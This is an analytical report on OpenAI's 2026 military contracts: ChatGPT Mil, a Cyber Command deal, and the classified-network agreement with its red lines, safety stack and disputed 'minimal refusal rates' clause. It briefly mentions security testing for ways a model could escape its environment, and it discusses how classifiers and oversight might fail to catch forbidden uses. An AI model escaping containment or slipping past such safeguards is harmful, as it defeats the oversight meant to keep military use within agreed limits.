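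The Pentagon launched the product, as ChatGPT Mil, on 31 August 2026, almost seven months after that announcement. In June an OpenAI official had expected to deploy it in early July. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* attributes the wait to months of security testing. A former defense official described such tests to Nextgov. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs Pentagon networks, builds a separate environment for the model. The National Security Agency, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, then looks for ways an attacker could break in or the model could get out.

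MeriTalk reported that ChatGPT Mil has Impact Level 5 accreditation, which means staff can use it for sensitive but unclassified information. It includes chat, file uploads, projects and custom chatbots. An OpenAI official suggested to Nextgov that Northern Command, which defends North America, might use it to plan disaster relief, and that logistics staff might use it to reconcile supply records or draft transport requirements. A person familiar with uses at OpenAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*) that most military work is unclassified and much of it is routine paperwork.

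The Pentagon counted 1.7 million users of GenAI.mil when it launched ChatGPT Mil. They had signed up while Gemini was the platform's main attraction, so the figure shows how many staff ChatGPT Mil could reach quickly, not how many have used it.

Unnamed officials from both OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov that they did not want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat. OpenAI has also said that ChatGPT needs too much computing power and too good a connection to suit combat. But the officials' preference is not a rule, and OpenAI wrote in February that the safeguards on the site support "all lawful uses", which would include lawful combat. The ban on classified material probably does more to keep ChatGPT Mil out of combat, because the military normally classifies its plans for strikes.

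Four months after OpenAI added weapons procurement to its list of forbidden uses, it advertised ChatGPT to the Pentagon for "drafting and reviewing procurement and contracting materials". In June 2025 OpenAI had said that every use under the prototype agreement must follow its usage policy, but it did not repeat this in the GenAI.mil announcement. At the launch, Joe Larson, who leads its government business, referred instead to its national security principles. It is therefore unclear whether the ban on weapons procurement applies to ChatGPT Mil.

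### Cyber Command and NATO

OpenAI's largest known payment from the Pentagon by early 2026 came from a little-noticed contract. On 16 October 2025, US Cyber Command, which defends military networks and attacks those of adversaries, signed a one-year agreement with the company for "AI platform training". The command committed the contract's full value of $3.5 million, according to HigherGov. That is 75 percent more than the Pentagon had committed under the prototype agreement, which had a $200 million ceiling.

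The three-word description could mean teaching people to use an AI platform or training the AI itself. Teaching people is more likely, because HigherGov lists the purchase under U012, the government's code for information technology training. The record does not show which OpenAI products the lessons covered, or whether Cyber Command later used those products in operations.

In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* (March 2026), Poulson explained that the deal had attracted little attention because Cyber Command had also used a prototype agreement, and such agreements do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending site. People had to log in to a different government site to find this one. The only earlier discussion Poulson found was a LinkedIn post by a procurement analysis firm.

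Poulson also pointed out that Paul Nakasone, a member of OpenAI's board, used to lead Cyber Command. OpenAI did not respond when Poulson asked whether it had done anything to manage a real or apparent conflict of interest. The question is reasonable, but Poulson presented no evidence that Nakasone had any part in the contract.

OpenAI's military work now extends beyond the United States. Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, reported that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help during an exercise in November 2026. This was more than a company demonstration because NATO's own staff built the agents. But an exercise is weaker evidence of military reliance on OpenAI than daily use of ChatGPT Mil would be.

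## How the 2026 agreement for classified networks limits military use

OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February 2026, within hours of the Pentagon breaking with the rival AI company Anthropic. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the procurement law scholar Tillipman (2026) traces the break to a January memo in which Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the Pentagon to add "any lawful use" wording to its AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but on 25 September an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain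 Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after the deal, sets out three red lines, which bar the use of the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It lists four safeguards: the contract, cloud-only deployment, a "safety stack" of technical protections that OpenAI runs, and OpenAI staff with security clearances.

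OpenAI's claim that its agreement has "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments", including Anthropic's, is doubtful. According to the blogger thezvi in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Anthropic's classified deployment already had classifiers that could refuse or flag requests, engineers working alongside the government, and red lines in the contract. OpenAI may still have won firmer control over its safeguards, since it is unclear whether Anthropic's contract guaranteed its controls or the Pentagon merely tolerated them.

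### What the contract forbids

OpenAI published two paragraphs of the contract. They let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to limits that cover less than the red lines do.

| Red line | Limit in the clauses published on 28 February | What the clause may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", as consistent with listed laws | Analysis of data bought from brokers |
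| No directing autonomous weapons | The system may not "independently direct" them where law or policy "requires human control" | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | The system may not take over decisions that already "require approval by a human decisionmaker" | Decisions that no rule reserves for a human |

The condition on the weapons limit matters most. American law restricts the use of force in general, but *All Lawful Use*, by anonymous contributors to Astral Codex Ten, found that only the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, specifically regulates autonomous weapons. Under the directive, designers must let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government has called "appropriate" a "flexible term" whose meaning can vary by weapon.

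A commander can also exercise judgment without controlling which target a weapon attacks. For example, a commander might send a drone into a defined area to attack any tank it finds, leaving the drone to select the tank. The Pentagon could therefore argue that the directive doesn't require human control of such a weapon, in which case OpenAI's contract wouldn't forbid using its model to direct one.

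The clauses still have some use, because if the Pentagon did something that its own rules prohibit, it would also break its contract, and OpenAI says it could then terminate. But the Pentagon initially decides what is lawful, and OpenAI would have to find out about the violation. Tillipman points out that termination comes after the misuse has occurred. Termination may also not be available. She cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic ordered the military to stop using it.

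OpenAI hasn't published its other remedies. Under ordinary procurement rules, a contractor usually has to keep working during a dispute and claim money later. Those rules don't cover the 2025 prototype agreement that the classified deployment grew out of, so OpenAI has only the remedies it negotiated.

### Whether the contract fixes today's rules

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, but OpenAI says that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", and that its models must therefore stay within those standards "even if those laws or policies change in the future". Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

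Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the agreement's published wording doesn't fix the law at a certain date. Courts normally read a phrase like "applicable law" to mean the law in force when the parties act under the contract. They cite *United States v. Winstar* (1996), a Supreme Court case about savings banks whose contracts required them to follow "all applicable statutes", which on their reading included statutes passed later. Lawyers who want to fix the law at a certain date add a "freezing clause", and OpenAI published no such clause.

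Some of their other precedents are less convincing. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a couple lost their free lifetime rail passes because Congress had since banned such passes. The case shows that a new prohibition overrides an old contract, but the worry about OpenAI's contract is that the Pentagon will loosen a rule. *Mottley* doesn't prevent the Pentagon from promising a supplier that it will follow a stricter standard than the law requires.

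The contract cites the directive by date, 25 January 2023, which is the best evidence for OpenAI's reading. But the date appears in a sentence about testing autonomous systems before deployment, and the limit on directing weapons refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. Howard and Versweyveld also think the testing sentence only describes the directive and doesn't oblige anyone to follow it. Even if OpenAI is right on both points, the contract fixes in place a directive that already permits some autonomous weapons.

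Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI concluded that the Pentagon had to follow only the law and its own policies, which it can change "whenever it wants". Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, called the wording after "all lawful use" mostly "window dressing", and Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed. Unpublished clauses may be stronger. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, said in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* that OpenAI could clarify the matter only by releasing the contract.

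### The safeguards outside the contract's wording

Under cloud-only deployment, the models run in data centers and not on "edge" devices such as a drone's onboard computer. This could stop the Pentagon from building an OpenAI model into a weapon that has to work without a connection. OpenAI can check compliance fairly easily, because it would have to hand over a copy of the model before anyone could install it on a drone. But the company overstates the limit when it argues that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment". Astral Codex Ten responds that a model in the cloud could steer a drone over a data link, as human pilots already do. Jamming and delay would make this a poor design for some weapons, but not all.

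The safety stack is the only safeguard that could block a forbidden use as it happens. OpenAI says it retains "full discretion" over the stack, won't supply models without safety training, and can run and update classifiers to verify that nobody crosses its red lines. Tillipman (2026), in *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, argues that this control could in practice restrict the Pentagon more than the contract terms Anthropic wanted.

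How far the agreement limits military use depends on whether OpenAI may block lawful uses. If a classifier stopped an analyst from tracking Americans in a way that Pentagon lawyers had approved, the Pentagon could cite "all lawful purposes" and OpenAI could cite its discretion over the stack. The published clauses don't settle which prevails. Hegseth's memo indicates the Pentagon's preference by calling for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

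OpenAI has commercial reasons to give way to the Pentagon. Altman told employees he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", and predicted that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. Nobody outside OpenAI and the Pentagon can check how the safety stack is configured. A classifier can also miss forbidden uses. For example, a request to sort a list of phone locations may not reveal whose phones they are.

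OpenAI's cleared engineers and researchers might notice such things. The company describes them as "in the loop", which could mean that they review requests as they come in or merely that they hear about problems later. Under the 27 February contract, which The Intercept obtained, the embedded engineers help government employees set up and use the system, and the Pentagon can send them to "combatant commands", the headquarters that run military operations. Engineers whose job is to make the system useful to commanders are badly placed to police how those commanders use it. Altman also told staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

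The same contract has a section titled "System Oversight", which might explain who can inspect or stop the military's use of the models. The government redacted the whole section. The papers released on Google's and xAI's agreements contain no such section, but this is weak evidence of a difference between the companies, because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts.

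### A model that proposes targets

Suppose an OpenAI model on a classified network reads intelligence reports and proposes forty targets. An officer approves each one, and pilots bomb them. This is close to current practice with another company's model. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude, running inside Palantir software, generated proposed targets for the American campaign in Iran.

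OpenAI's contract allows the military to use its model when an officer decides to attack a legitimate military target with a piloted aircraft, because such an attack is a lawful purpose. The weapons limit doesn't apply, because a piloted aircraft isn't an autonomous weapon and the model isn't directing it. The limit on high-stakes decisions doesn't apply either, because the officer makes the decision.

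The answer is less certain if the officer approves all forty targets in a few minutes. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) warns of human review "in name only" and cites Israel's Lavender system, whose users spent less than a minute on each AI-generated target. OpenAI could argue that the model had effectively made the decision. But the published clauses don't specify how long an officer must spend on a target or what evidence the officer must see, and the Pentagon would interpret them.

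Cloud-only deployment does not prevent the military from using the models to choose targets, since a model in a data center can still produce a target list. OpenAI's staff might notice hurried approvals of those targets but could not overrule them. The remaining safeguard is the safety stack. The public version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to prioritize targets for drone strikes, and OpenAI could keep that refusal in the military version, but its red lines don't require it to. Even read strictly, they prohibit directing autonomous weapons and automating high-stakes decisions, but not advising a person who chooses whom to bomb.

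### What the March amendment added

On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording on surveillance. The original clause covered only "private information", and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that this left out location records, browsing histories and financial data bought from brokers. The Pentagon buys such data. Mulligan had written on X that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to collect or analyze commercial data at scale, but The Intercept pointed to a declassified 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that described the practice.

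Under the amendment, the Pentagon may not intentionally use the system "for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The ban covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" with commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI added that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use the services without a new agreement. Mulligan named three of these agencies: the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). An official from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had mentioned ChatGPT as a possible tool in March 2023.

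Astral Codex Ten warned that the Pentagon could buy data on the whole population and have a model give every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. The original clause did little to prevent this. The amendment seems to forbid it, because scoring citizens one by one is deliberate and the ban covers the "use" of bought data.

Laperruque sees two ways the government could get around the new wording. The government has long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already holds, and the published text defines neither "tracking" nor "monitoring". The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may also leave Americans unprotected when their data arrives as part of a larger purchase. US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one percent of those users were American, the command acquired the movements of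 nearly a million Americans without setting out to track them.

The exclusion of intelligence agencies may be a stronger protection, because it depends on who uses the system, not on what they intend. Laperruque asks whether it would stop an agency from getting another part of the Pentagon to run its searches. It is also unclear whether the contract includes the exclusion. Carson, who co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, told The Intercept that he didn't believe it did. Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place", so OpenAI doesn't regard the exclusion as permanent.

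When Axios reported the amendment, the two sides had agreed on the wording but had not formally signed it. The contract that The Intercept later obtained is dated 27 February, so it does not show what they signed afterward. Bullock called the new surveillance language "a significant improvement" and noted that it did not address autonomous weapons.

### Protests by staff and the public

The amendment followed several days of protest. Altman had approached the Pentagon to rework the contract, and he conceded that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and that OpenAI should not have rushed to announce it on a Friday. He had publicly backed Anthropic's limits that week while negotiating his own agreement, according to a report in The Atlantic summarized by the Ukrainian site Hvylya. Less than a day after Altman announced the deal, President Trump said the United States had bombed Iran.

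Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, Fortune (2026) reported, including nearly 100 from OpenAI, according to Hvylya. They asked both companies to keep refusing Pentagon demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight", as quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Hvylya wrote that the letter emerged after Altman announced the deal, but Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that employees had begun signing it the day before the announcement. The early signatures therefore show support for Anthropic's limits rather than a judgment of OpenAI's contract. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI research scientist, criticized the contract directly, writing on X that he did not think "this deal was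 worth it".

Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI on 7 March. In her statement, she accepted that AI matters for national security but said OpenAI had deliberated too little about limits on spying on Americans without a court's oversight and on "lethal autonomy without human authorization" (quoted in Oreskovic, 2026, *A high profile OpenAI departure points straight at the Pentagon deal*). She objected to how OpenAI made the decision and did not claim that the contract permitted either practice.

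The resignation and her reasons for it are well established, but some reports inflated her position. Reuters' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026) called her head of robotics and consumer hardware. In a statement added to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026), OpenAI replied that she was responsible for hardware and operations within the robotics division, and that other people led that division and consumer hardware. Oreskovic's description of her job is close to OpenAI's.

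The organizers of a boycott called QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken part, but Farrant (2026) noted that this included people who had only shared a message or signed up on the campaign's website. Better evidence comes from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, which found that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent in a day on 28 February, as Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reported. The usual daily change was about 9 percent. The increase was sharp, but it doesn't measure how many customers OpenAI lost. About fifty people demonstrated outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 3 March, some of them over jobs and the environment, according to Futurism.

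Tillipman attributes the amendment to this backlash, not to any formal legal review. The protesters had also objected to autonomous weapons, but OpenAI announced no change to the weapons clause.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept sued for the contract papers, asking only for final, signed documents. Among those it received was an expanded version of OpenAI's prototype agreement, numbered P00003, which required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

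According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document with this phrase was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed time to investigate. Days after that, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and promised to provide the correct one, but gave no date. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it.

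Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the document seemed to be an earlier draft. "We rejected that language," he said, adding that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The Pentagon said only that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which would be true even if the phrase had been in force from 6 February until the two sides signed a new version on 27 February. Evans's denial also covers that period, because he said OpenAI had "never agreed" to such wording.

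OpenAI's account is plausible, since agencies sometimes release the wrong file and companies sometimes strike out terms they dislike. But none of the released documents is labeled a draft, and the government's lawyer changed position only after the press had called OpenAI. The Pentagon could settle this by releasing the version signed on 6 February. Both sides' accounts imply that the Pentagon asked for the wording, which fits Hegseth's memo.

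Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thought the phrase likely referred to "little or no safeguards". A milder reading is that the Pentagon wanted fewer mistaken refusals, such as a model declining to translate a captured document because it mentions explosives. Any military model will need to refuse less often than the public ChatGPT, so what matters is which requests it still refuses. The 27 February contract has the same heading on testing and refining "Mission Models", but the government redacted all the text beneath it.
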